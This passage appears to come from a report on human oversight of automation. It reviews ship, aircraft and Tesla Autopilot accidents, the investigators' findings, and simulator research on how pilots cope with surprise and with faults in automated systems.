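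The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed sensor and agreed almost exactly, so the alarm never sounded. The installer had also left the receiver's external alarm connection unused. A loud alarm connected there would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

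The officers believed that the GPS was working. On earlier trips, when buildings or the ship's own structure had blocked the signal, the map had jumped and the position alarm had usually sounded. Neither happened on this trip. The NTSB describes this as a reversal of primary and backup, in which a crew stops checking the main indicator and waits for the backup alarm.

A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, was working throughout. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being many miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The hourly plotting did not reveal the error because the officers were plotting the same wrong positions that appeared on the map.

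On the last evening there were plenty of signs outside the ship:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the start of the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he reported to the captain that the ship had passed the right one.
- The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. He told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
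- From about 20:30 lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report and did nothing.
- The depth alarm was at zero, its harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres. At 3 metres it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

The Royal Majesty accident is a nearly pure case of a missed fault because little else was wrong. The weather was clear and the sea calm, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. It listed the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act as parts of the probable cause. The officers had learned the system only on the job. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless system could lose interest in it.

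### Strasbourg, 1992

The crew of an Air Inter Airbus A320 had about 45 seconds to notice the wrong mode, whereas the crew of the Royal Majesty had more than a day. On the night of 20 January 1992, the aircraft was approaching Strasbourg from Lyon when it hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew had planned a different approach but switched to the one they were flying when the controller warned them of a delay.

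Pilots could set the A320's autopilot to descend at a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode) or along a slope in degrees (flight path angle mode). Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. The captain had told his co-pilot that the slope for this approach was 3.3 degrees. According to *Airbus A320-111*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window would have shown "-3.3" for that slope and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A small label nearby showed the mode.

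The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The planned rate was about 800, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. At that rate, the aircraft would have been at about 4,300 feet when it reached the point where it crashed, which was at 2,620 feet.

The pilots presumably thought they were on a normal slope. Both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They had never flown together before, communicated poorly and left out several required callouts. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. The ground was then 1,000 feet below, about 18 seconds away at their descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

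Mode confusion is the leading explanation for the accident to Airbus A320 F-GGED on 20 January 1992, but the Commission of Investigation did not establish it. The commission considered a misunderstanding over the mode, or a wrongly displayed value, quite probable, and a fault in the control panel very improbable. An excerpt from its recommendations on crews lists an unintentional command by the crew as one of several theories. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the commission nevertheless thought that the design could make certain errors more likely.

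The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320. Less than seven weeks earlier, in another A320, he had seen a descent steepen unexpectedly to 5,000 feet per minute, overridden the autopilot and levelled off. The airline and the manufacturer never explained that event, and it may have had a different cause, but it shows that he could correct such a descent when he noticed it in time.

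### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand on the approach to Nagoya. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The engines gained power and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The captain noticed that the aircraft was in go-around mode, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, but the crew kept trying to land.

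They then engaged the autopilot with the aircraft still in go-around mode, so the autopilot commanded a climb while the co-pilot pushed the control wheel forward to descend. His push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot tilted the whole horizontal tail the other way until it reached its full nose-up limit. For a while the two movements partly cancelled out, an example of how automation can hide a growing problem, as Bainbridge described.

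Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), found that the cockpit had no warning that directly alerted the crew to the tail's position. The co-pilot felt strong resistance in the wheel and kept pushing, as the captain had told him to. Their actions suggest they expected that pushing hard enough would bring the aircraft down to its approach path. The commission found that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the effects of overriding the autopilot, and that Airbus's manual was unclear on the subject.

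The Bielefeld account adds that the captain repeatedly told the co-pilot to disconnect the autopilot, which happened about 40 seconds after he noticed the mode. By then the tail was far out of position. An automatic protection against stalling added engine power, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to climb away after all, but the aircraft rose steeply, stalled and crashed. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer System Precipitated Japan Jet Crash, Probe Finds* gives the death toll as 264.

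As at Three Mile Island, there had been earlier warnings. By 1991, operators had reported three similar incidents with the same type of aircraft. In 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus did not make the change mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Within two weeks of the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered the airline to complete the work promptly, and the airline finished in September. The commission listed the lever's design, the crew's actions and the missing modification among the causes.

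### What pilots knew about their modes

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how common similar gaps in knowledge were among ordinary pilots, something accidents can't show. They collected airline pilots' accounts of being surprised by the automation and observed pilots learning to fly a highly automated airliner. They then gave experienced pilots tasks in a simulator to test what they knew about the flight-management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The pilots generally coped with routine tasks, but in unusual situations with little time, some lost track of the active mode or could not predict what the system would do next.

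This fits Bainbridge's account of how knowledge develops. A pilot who uses the same few modes every day gets no feedback on the others and may not know that he has a gap. Some modes also change without anyone selecting them, as the GPS receiver's did on the Royal Majesty and the flight director's did on Air France 447 in 2009. But Sarter and Woods chose tasks that would expose weaknesses, so their results show that experienced pilots had these gaps but give little evidence of how often the gaps caused trouble on ordinary flights.

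The FAA reviewed the same problem with foreign authorities, manufacturers and airlines, and published its team's report in June 1996. The team found that crews had trouble understanding what the automation could do and why it behaved as it did, and that they could lose track of its mode and the aircraft's flight path. The team also looked for causes in design, training and regulation, as well as in individual crews' actions.

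Evidence from shipping was similar. The NTSB's report on the Royal Majesty cites a study of 100 marine accidents, which found that inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 and poor design to about a third. Because the study looked only at accidents, it can't show how much either factor raised the risk.

### Remedies and their evidence by 2008

By 2008 investigators and regulators broadly agreed on which remedies to try, but the evidence for them varied considerably. The best evidence was for the ground proximity warning system, which does not depend on modes and sounds when an aircraft is getting dangerously close to the ground, whatever the reason. US airliners had to carry it after a 1974 crash near Washington. According to the FAA, aircraft under control crashed into terrain an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975. There were no such crashes in 1975, two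 in 1976, two in 1977 and one in 1978, and then only three more, in 1985 and 1989. Air traffic procedures also changed, so the system may not account for the whole decline. Crews described 64 warnings to a confidential reporting scheme between 1983 and 1991, and in at least 35 cases they believed the warning had prevented an accident.

The Air Inter aircraft at Strasbourg had no ground proximity warning system. Early versions gave frequent false alarms, including in French trials in the 1970s, and France did not make the equipment compulsory. The airline had begun buying it for its A320s but had not started installing it. Crews who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. An alert also has to be switched on at a useful setting, and the Royal Majesty's depth alarm was not.

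Engineers could verify that the modified autopilot disconnected when a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls, which removed the conflict that had built up at Nagoya. The change did not help a crew that didn't notice a fault and so never touched the controls. The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, which went further than Airbus's original modification.

The display changes were sensible, but there was less evidence that they worked. Crashes that investigators could trace to a misread mode were too rare for a before-and-after count like the one for ground proximity warnings. After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the window to show "-3300" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is much harder to mistake for "-3.3". The Commission of Investigation also recommended showing the chosen value on the pilot's main flight display, alongside its effect. The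 Royal Majesty grounding showed the limits of labelling, because the ship's officers knew what the letters meant but did not notice them when reading the numbers on the same screen. The NTSB therefore asked for alarms that kept sounding until silenced, and for systems that automatically compared independent position receivers.

Training was the most common recommendation after all three accidents. Bainbridge had already cited experiments with process operators that showed what kind was needed. Simple pictures of a control panel could teach people to recognize faults that showed up in a steady display, but faults that developed over time required a simulator that changed as the trainee watched. Recognition training alone did not prepare people for faults they had never seen, so Bainbridge suggested teaching general strategies instead. She also remarked that it was ironic to train operators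 to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

The Japanese commission recommended more training for China Airlines' crews but doubted that training would be enough. It argued that people think less well under stress and that routine instruction can only partly prepare a crew for functions they rarely use. It asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design of the automatic flight system with that in mind.

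## After Air France 447: surprise, training and the courts, 2012–2026

In 2009 ice blocked the speed probes of Air France 447 and its autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled back on them until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognized the stall, although a warning sounded for part of the time, and within minutes the aircraft fell into the Atlantic. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, argued in its 2012 report that the startle effect had played a major part in the loss of control, and that airline training did too little to prepare pilots for the unexpected. A single accident can't show whether a crew that expected the fault would have done better. Researchers can test this in a simulator by giving the same pilot the same stall with and without warning.

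In a stall, the wings meet the air too steeply and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Many airliners warn of a stall with a stick shaker, which rattles the control column.

### Stalls without warning

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, ran an early test of how pilots respond to unexpected emergencies with the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They started from the observation that crews in several recent crashes had failed to use skills they had learned in training, according to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Eighteen pilots faced emergencies in a simulator, some presented as in training and some unannounced. They responded more slowly to the unannounced ones and had trouble applying procedures they knew.

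Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, tested 45 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737. They briefed the pilots on stall recovery, then asked them to fly what the researchers called a familiarization approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington. At 2,100 feet the simulator added a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds, which reduced the aircraft's airspeed enough to stall it. All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the briefed procedure exactly, and only 19 kept the nose down until the stick shaker stopped. One pilot raised the nose after adding full thrust, rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet, while another who followed the procedure lost 610 feet.

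The briefed procedure was new. Pilots had previously learned to add power and lose as little height as possible, so some of the 45 may have done that out of habit. The study also had no comparison run in which pilots expected the same stall, so it can't separate the effect of surprise from that of poor technique.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) supplied that comparison. Twenty airline pilots, averaging almost 7,000 flying hours, practised recoveries in a simulator in the Netherlands. Each then met an identical stall twice. Before one, the researchers told the pilot that a stall was coming. Before the other, they said the experiment had moved on to illusions of balance, and they asked the pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began. The order of the two varied between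 pilots. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 20, who met each of four standards.

| Step in the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before steering | 11 | 6 |
| Push the nose down before levelling the wings | 16 | 6 |
| Push down promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Trim the aircraft nose-down | 9 | 3 |

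No pilot met more standards in the unexpected stall than in the expected one, and five met three fewer. Pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond to the unexpected stall and 2.0 to the expected one, though some of the difference came from looking away at the sickness scale. Even when they expected the stall, half the pilots didn't push down well enough to meet the third standard. They had only a short session to learn the procedure, and the results don't rule out that fully proficient pilots would withstand surprise.

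Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. On scales from 0 to 10, pilots rated the unexpected stall 8.4 for surprise but 4.3 for startle, and their anxiety was hardly higher than in the expected stall. The experiment therefore tested the role of surprise in the BEA's explanation more than that of startle. *Keep Calm and Reframe*, a later summary for the industry by Landman, Groen and colleagues, concludes that even a minor surprise can make pilots respond by reflex instead of analysing the situation, and that stress can severely impair their ability to form a new picture of it.

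### Noticing the fault and acting on it

Another experiment at NASA Ames bears on Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Their navigation was worse. Without the flight-management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. The others mostly knew how to work the older equipment but made errors in keeping track of where they were and what came next.

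The researchers then gave each pilot three instrument faults: a lagging altimeter, a skewed heading indicator and a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. They had secretly disabled the messages that would normally report such faults. The pilots said aloud that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases. Even so, 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height, although other altimeters in the cockpit read correctly. Fifteen flew by the false airspeed until the stick shaker went off. At the first shake, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem with no more than two such warnings, and the other half set off between four and thirteen.

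An experimenter also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot flying, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault. The correlation was strong (0.76), but it comes from 16 people and doesn't show that mind wandering caused the stall warnings. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better than the rest.

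Another experiment, at Delft University of Technology, gave 20 airline pilots a subtler airspeed fault. From takeoff, the displayed speed fell away from the true speed by one knot every second. Pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average. The crew of Air France 447 had only about four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact, though that fault was sudden and much easier to notice.

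These results suggest that an experienced pilot usually notices quickly that something is wrong, but may take much longer to work out what it is and may fly badly in the meantime. They probably overstate pilots' ability to notice, since volunteers in a simulator expect something unusual to happen. That matters little for Air France 447, whose crew were alerted when the autopilot disconnected, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty missed their fault for a day. The pilots of Air France 447 had to fly by hand with speed readings they couldn't trust, and recognize a stall they had caused themselves.

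The BEA's explanation fits the first seconds well but the minutes that followed much less well. Surprise makes trained pilots slower and less orderly, and it disrupts the action that ends a stall, lowering the nose. But all 65 pilots in the two stall experiments recovered, some of them clumsily. They had been briefed recently, and they faced a stall without false speed readings. None of the experiments put two pilots at cruising height with unreliable speeds and a full stall at once, the combination that the crew of Air France 447 met. A crew might stay confused for minutes mainly because its instruments disagree and its warnings come and go, rather than because of a brief shock at the start.

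### What regulators changed

The BEA made 41 recommendations, and regulators acted most clearly on those about training. They were also responding to the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, which also involved a stall. Schroeder and colleagues wrote that American airline pilots would be trained to recover from a full stall by early 2019. The US rule also requires pilots to practise slow flight and flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed. Since December 2019 European pilots have had to complete an upset-recovery course, with at least three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane, before qualifying on their first airliner type. In 2015 both the FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended including surprise and startle in such training.

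The BEA's cockpit recommendations were more tentative. It asked for design reviews of the flight director, which had come back in a different mode during the flight, and of the stall warning, which had stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. These reviews did not have to lead to any changes. The BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack gauge, which would have shown the crew directly the angle at which the wings met the air. Regulators did not make the gauge compulsory on airliners generally.

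Pilots must learn to react at once to a stall warning, but to practise recovering from a full stall they have to fly on past it. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this conflict by switching off the stick shaker while pilots entered their practice stalls. One of the nine test pilots they consulted was still wary, because airline pilots learn to treat the warning as the edge of a cliff and he didn't want to take that belief away. Most of the test pilots also thought the simulator shook too gently in a stall, even after the researchers had more than doubled the strength of the shaking. Pilots who have practised only with weak shaking may not recognize a real stall.

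The way pilots practise also seems to matter. In the main part of the Delft experiment, two groups of ten pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft that most of them did not know. One group knew each time which failure was coming and practised it in much the same form. The other knew only that something would go wrong, and the fault, its timing and the wind kept changing. Both groups then flew a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder weakened. Nine of the ten pilots from the unpredictable sessions landed on the runway, compared with two from the predictable ones. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control.

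The two groups took about the same time to name the engine failure, roughly 20 seconds. They differed in how they handled the aircraft afterwards, especially in how much thrust they used as it slowed for landing. This is good evidence that varied practice helps, but the researchers tested the pilots soon after the practice, so we can't tell from this study how long the benefit lasts. Airline pilots may not need a simulator lesson until years later.

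Some airlines also teach pilots a short routine for steadying themselves after a surprise. In an experiment published by EASA, pilots who used one were better at gathering information after an unexpected event. More recently, *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues) reports interviews with ten pilots about what they think of such routines, and *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of airline pilots on their experience of using a method in service. Pilots' accounts can show whether they remember the routine and find it usable, but not whether it would have stopped someone from pulling back on the controls in the first few seconds.

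### The criminal case

Air France and Airbus went on trial in Paris in 2022 on charges of involuntary manslaughter. Both companies blamed the pilots. Lawyers for the victims' families replied that the companies had known about the problem with the speed probes and that the crew had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. According to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447*, the French pilots' union SNPL had joined the case as a civil party to argue that a combination of technical, operational and organizational failures caused the accident.

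In April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. It found them negligent and recognized several civil faults, but saw no certain causal link between the negligence and the crash. According to Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the judge said in court that a probable link was not enough for a criminal offence. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed after the acquittal. Zougmore's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that at the second trial, which ran for eight weeks between September and December 2025, they asked for convictions, arguing that the companies were criminally liable despite the pilots' errors.

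On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, which CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* puts at a few minutes of either company's revenue. The judges held that the first court was wrong to consider the faults apart from the chain of events that led to the crash. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, they relied on earlier case law under which a fault can support a conviction even if it was only one of the causes of the harm. In their view, the companies' accumulated faults had created the situation that made the crash possible.

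The court found four faults on Airbus's side, two of them connected with the probes. By the day of the crash, Airbus knew of 20 incidents of probe icing at high altitude, but it underestimated how serious the failure was and did not properly inform the airlines that used the probes. Air France had given its pilots no relevant training for several systems appearing to fail at once, and had paid too little attention to reports from crews who had been through similar incidents. The court reasoned that the crew didn't understand why they saw the aircraft's systems degrade, because nobody had told them enough about ice crystals blocking the probes and what would follow.

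The 20 incidents can support either side. They gave Airbus a warning it had time to act on, but none ended in a crash, so the fault was survivable, which is the core of the case against the pilots' handling. But the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the pilots had gone to the limit of what they could do and that nothing could be held against them. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That is hard to reconcile with the BEA's finding that the crew's control inputs stalled the aircraft, unless the phrase refers to blame. The court itself included the pilots' actions in the causal chain.

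The experiments support the appeal court's view of training more than its view of the pilots. They make it likely that a crew with varied, unannounced practice would have had a better chance, but they can't show that Flight 447's crew would have recovered. The first court wanted something close to that certainty and didn't find it. The experiments also give some support to the companies, because the pilots at NASA Ames who had practised puzzling instrument readings in ordinary recurrent training gained no measurable advantage from it. Air France might still have lost the aircraft after adding a lesson on blocked probes, if the lesson had been as predictable as most.

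Both companies said they would challenge the convictions before the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. CNA expected any appeal to focus on points of law rather than on what happened in the cockpit.

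## Tesla Autopilot's first fatal crashes, 2016–2019

When Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, ordinary car owners began supervising automation, a job similar to one that airline pilots train for years to do. The owners' training was a manual and an on-screen agreement. The NTSB investigated four crashes that happened with Autopilot on between May 2016 and March 2019, three of which killed the Tesla's driver.

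### How Autopilot checked on the driver

Autopilot combined two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver chose, slowed behind slower traffic and sped up when the lane ahead cleared. Autosteer kept the car in its lane by following the painted lines and the vehicle in front. This made Autopilot a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. The cars also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked whether or not Autopilot was on.

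Tesla's instructions said that Autosteer was for highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, but the software let drivers switch Autopilot on wherever the car detected lane markings.

The car checked that the driver was paying attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force a hand exerts on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it flashed a message on the instrument panel. If the driver did not respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder one, and finally slowed to a stop. On the car in the first crash, the first message appeared after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. At lower speeds, it appeared only on some curves.

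A driver could pass Autopilot's steering-torque check without looking at the road, since a hand resting on the wheel usually produced enough torque. In the version current in early 2018, pressing a button on the steering wheel or adjusting the cruise speed also restarted the check's timer. The check sometimes missed an attentive driver's hands if their touch was very light. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB's report on the Mountain View crash, called steering torque an ineffective substitute for measuring a driver's engagement, since driving is mostly a visual task.

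### Two trucks crossing the highway

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, where the limit was 65. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the semitrailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. His last action, a little under two minutes earlier, was to raise the cruise speed to 74.

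The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars and can require recalls, investigated why and reported that the emergency braking worked only if the camera and the radar agreed on a target (NHTSA, 2017). The camera's software recognized vehicles by comparing them with a large set of images of vehicles' rear ends, and the radar was meant to detect vehicles traveling in the same direction as the Tesla. The side of a trailer crossing the road fit neither description.

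NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla's driver for at least seven seconds. A motorist driving behind the truck saw the Tesla come over a rise before the truck began to turn, and thought the car would need to slow down.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected torque on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The car showed a visual warning seven times and followed it with the first chime six times. The equal numbers of warnings and touches suggest that the driver mostly touched the wheel when the car prompted him. Nobody knows what he was doing just before the crash. Investigators found no evidence that he was using his phone or computers, but the phone and one laptop were too damaged to rule it out.

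The NTSB listed the probable causes of the crash as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

Almost three years later, a similar crash killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports that at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm's private driveway without stopping, intending to cross the southbound lanes. The Tesla, doing 68 mph in a 55 mph zone, went under the truck's trailer. Again, the car did not classify the crossing truck as a hazard, gave no warning and did not slow down, and the driver took no evasive action.

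The driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for nearly the last eight of them. That was far too short for the car's hands-off warning to appear, and too short for a vigilance decrement. If he was relying on Autopilot, as the NTSB concluded, he had probably formed the habit on earlier drives.

The NTSB found the same probable cause as in the Williston crash, but it also faulted Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and faulted NHTSA for having no method of verifying that manufacturers set such limits. The highway had cross-traffic, with more than 34 roads and driveways joining it within about five miles of the crash.

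### A parked fire engine

The crash in Culver City, California, on the morning of 22 January 2018 killed nobody. A Model S was following an SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire engine attending an earlier collision was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle in front moved right to go around it. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph.

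In the Culver City crash, the car detected the obstacle only 0.49 seconds before impact. It gave a collision warning and travelled about 22 more feet, but the emergency braking did not engage. According to Tesla's Model X manual, the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, if the vehicle in front moved out of the way. The crash closely matched this description, although it happened well below 50 mph.

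The Tesla driver could not see the fire engine until the vehicle ahead changed lanes, which left him only seconds to react. He never saw it, according to E&E News' *Feds*, and his distractions included the radio, a bagel and coffee, and possibly a phone. He was not texting or talking on the phone, according to Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019). Autopilot had been on for nearly 14 minutes, and for most of that time the car detected no hands on the wheel, though it warned him several times.

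NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) gives the probable cause of the crash as the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

### Mountain View: the car steered toward the barrier

In the Mountain View, California, crash, Autopilot steered out of a clear lane, whereas in the other three it failed to respond to something blocking the lane.

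On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old Apple software engineer was driving a Tesla Model X in the carpool lane of US Highway 101, which he took to work several times a week. At Mountain View, a second carpool lane splits off to the left toward State Route 85. A gore, a triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, separates the two lanes and has a white line along each side. It is 630 feet long and widens to about 17 feet, where a concrete barrier begins. A crash attenuator, a metal cushion that crumples to slow a car, stood in front of the barrier.

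The car's own log recorded the last ten seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the attenuator | Speed | What the car was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 938 feet | 66 mph | Following another car about 84 feet ahead |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | 64 mph | Steering left, toward the gore |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | 62 mph | Driving down the middle of the gore, with no car detected ahead |
| 1.9 | 190 feet | 65 mph | Accelerating toward the set speed of 75 mph |
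| 0 | 0 | 71 mph | Hitting the attenuator |

The car the Tesla had been following stayed in the carpool lane. Once the Tesla was in the gore, its cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated, as it would in any empty lane. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not crash attenuators. The driver did not brake or steer. He died in hospital that afternoon.

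The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. Tesla's engineers thought it had probably either briefly lost its prediction of the lane or detected a stronger line on the left side of the gore. The line on the right side was worn and faded over the first half of the gore, and low sun was shining toward the camera from slightly to the left. Investigators who drove past a few days later at the same time of day noticed minor glare but could easily see the lines. The NTSB attributed the turn to limitations of the software that processed the camera's images.

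#### The hands and the phone

Judged by the torque he applied to the steering wheel, this driver was far more engaged than the one at Williston. The car detected his hands for 66 percent of the time that Autopilot was on during the 28-minute trip. It gave him two visual warnings and one chime, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last minute it detected no torque 43 percent of the time, including the final six seconds, and gave no warning. At that speed, with a car in front, the software allowed three minutes without hands detected on the wheel, long enough to travel more than three miles at 65 mph.

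A strategy game was open in the foreground on the driver's work phone when the car crashed. Over the preceding 11.5 minutes, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, about what online play uses and far more than at any other time in the previous 12 hours. According to the logs, the same game was running during his commute on each of the four previous days, with Autopilot on. The records don't establish whether he was holding the phone, and his wife told investigators that he never played while driving. But he did not react as the car drove more than 500 feet through the gore, past traffic cones and a fallen barricade. The NTSB concluded that he was most likely distracted by the game.

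#### The same swerve, caught twice

The driver's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered the car toward the same gore on numerous occasions before the crash. The NTSB checked 15 days of the car's morning commutes and found two likely instances, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times the car steered left, and within two seconds the driver turned the wheel back to the right, which overrode Autosteer. The car detected his hands on the wheel both times. After the second swerve, four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

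These two recoveries are the best available comparison for the crash, because the driver, the car and the place were the same. When he was holding the wheel and evidently watching, he corrected the fault with time to spare. The recoveries also show that he knew what Autopilot could do wrong. He owned the car, followed videos about Autopilot and had complained about this spot, but his knowledge didn't keep him watching. One possible reason is that nothing happened there on most mornings, although the NTSB's check was too narrow to count every swerve.

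#### The damaged cushion

Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a Toyota Prius hit the same attenuator at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage to the state's transportation department, which took eight days to discover it and had not replaced the attenuator when the Tesla crashed. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. Soon after the crash, Tesla called the attenuator's condition "the reason the crash was so severe" in blog posts quoted in Fully Loaded's *Vehicle drove into damaged 'crash cushion', according to preliminary US report*.

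Drivers had damaged this attenuator at least 12 times since 2006, most of them presumably without using automation, so the junction was difficult for people too. That helps explain why the crash was fatal and perhaps why the software misread the lane markings, but not why nobody corrected the car for six seconds.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore area because of the system's limitations, and the driver not responding because of distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed. Of the four probable causes, only this one begins with an action by the automation.

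### Tesla, the NTSB and NHTSA

Tesla held that the driver was responsible and had been told so repeatedly. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. Before using Autosteer, owners had to accept a notice saying that it did not make the car autonomous, and each time they switched it on, the car displayed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. After the Culver City findings, Tesla said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019) that the system reminded drivers to stay attentive and withheld Autopilot from those who ignored the warnings. Tesla also said that, by its own data, drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. That comparison may be misleading because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

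Tesla told the NTSB that limits on where the system could operate did not apply to Level 2 driver assistance, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB replied that drivers predictably misuse such systems, and that a design that depends on them never doing so is bound to fail. After the 2016 Williston crash, it had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict their systems to suitable roads and find better ways to detect whether drivers are engaged. By February 2020, all but Tesla had responded.

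After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened some of the intervals before a warning and made Autopilot lock out a driver who let the warnings escalate three times. An update in June 2018 added an immediate alert if the car found unusual lane lines, or no valid lane, while the driver's hands were off the wheel. The NTSB said it was unknown whether these changes would have prevented the Mountain View crash. It noted that even the shortest of the new standard intervals, 10 seconds at 90 mph, gave the car time to travel a quarter of a mile. European rules already required a warning within 15 seconds at any speed, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars sold in Europe complied.

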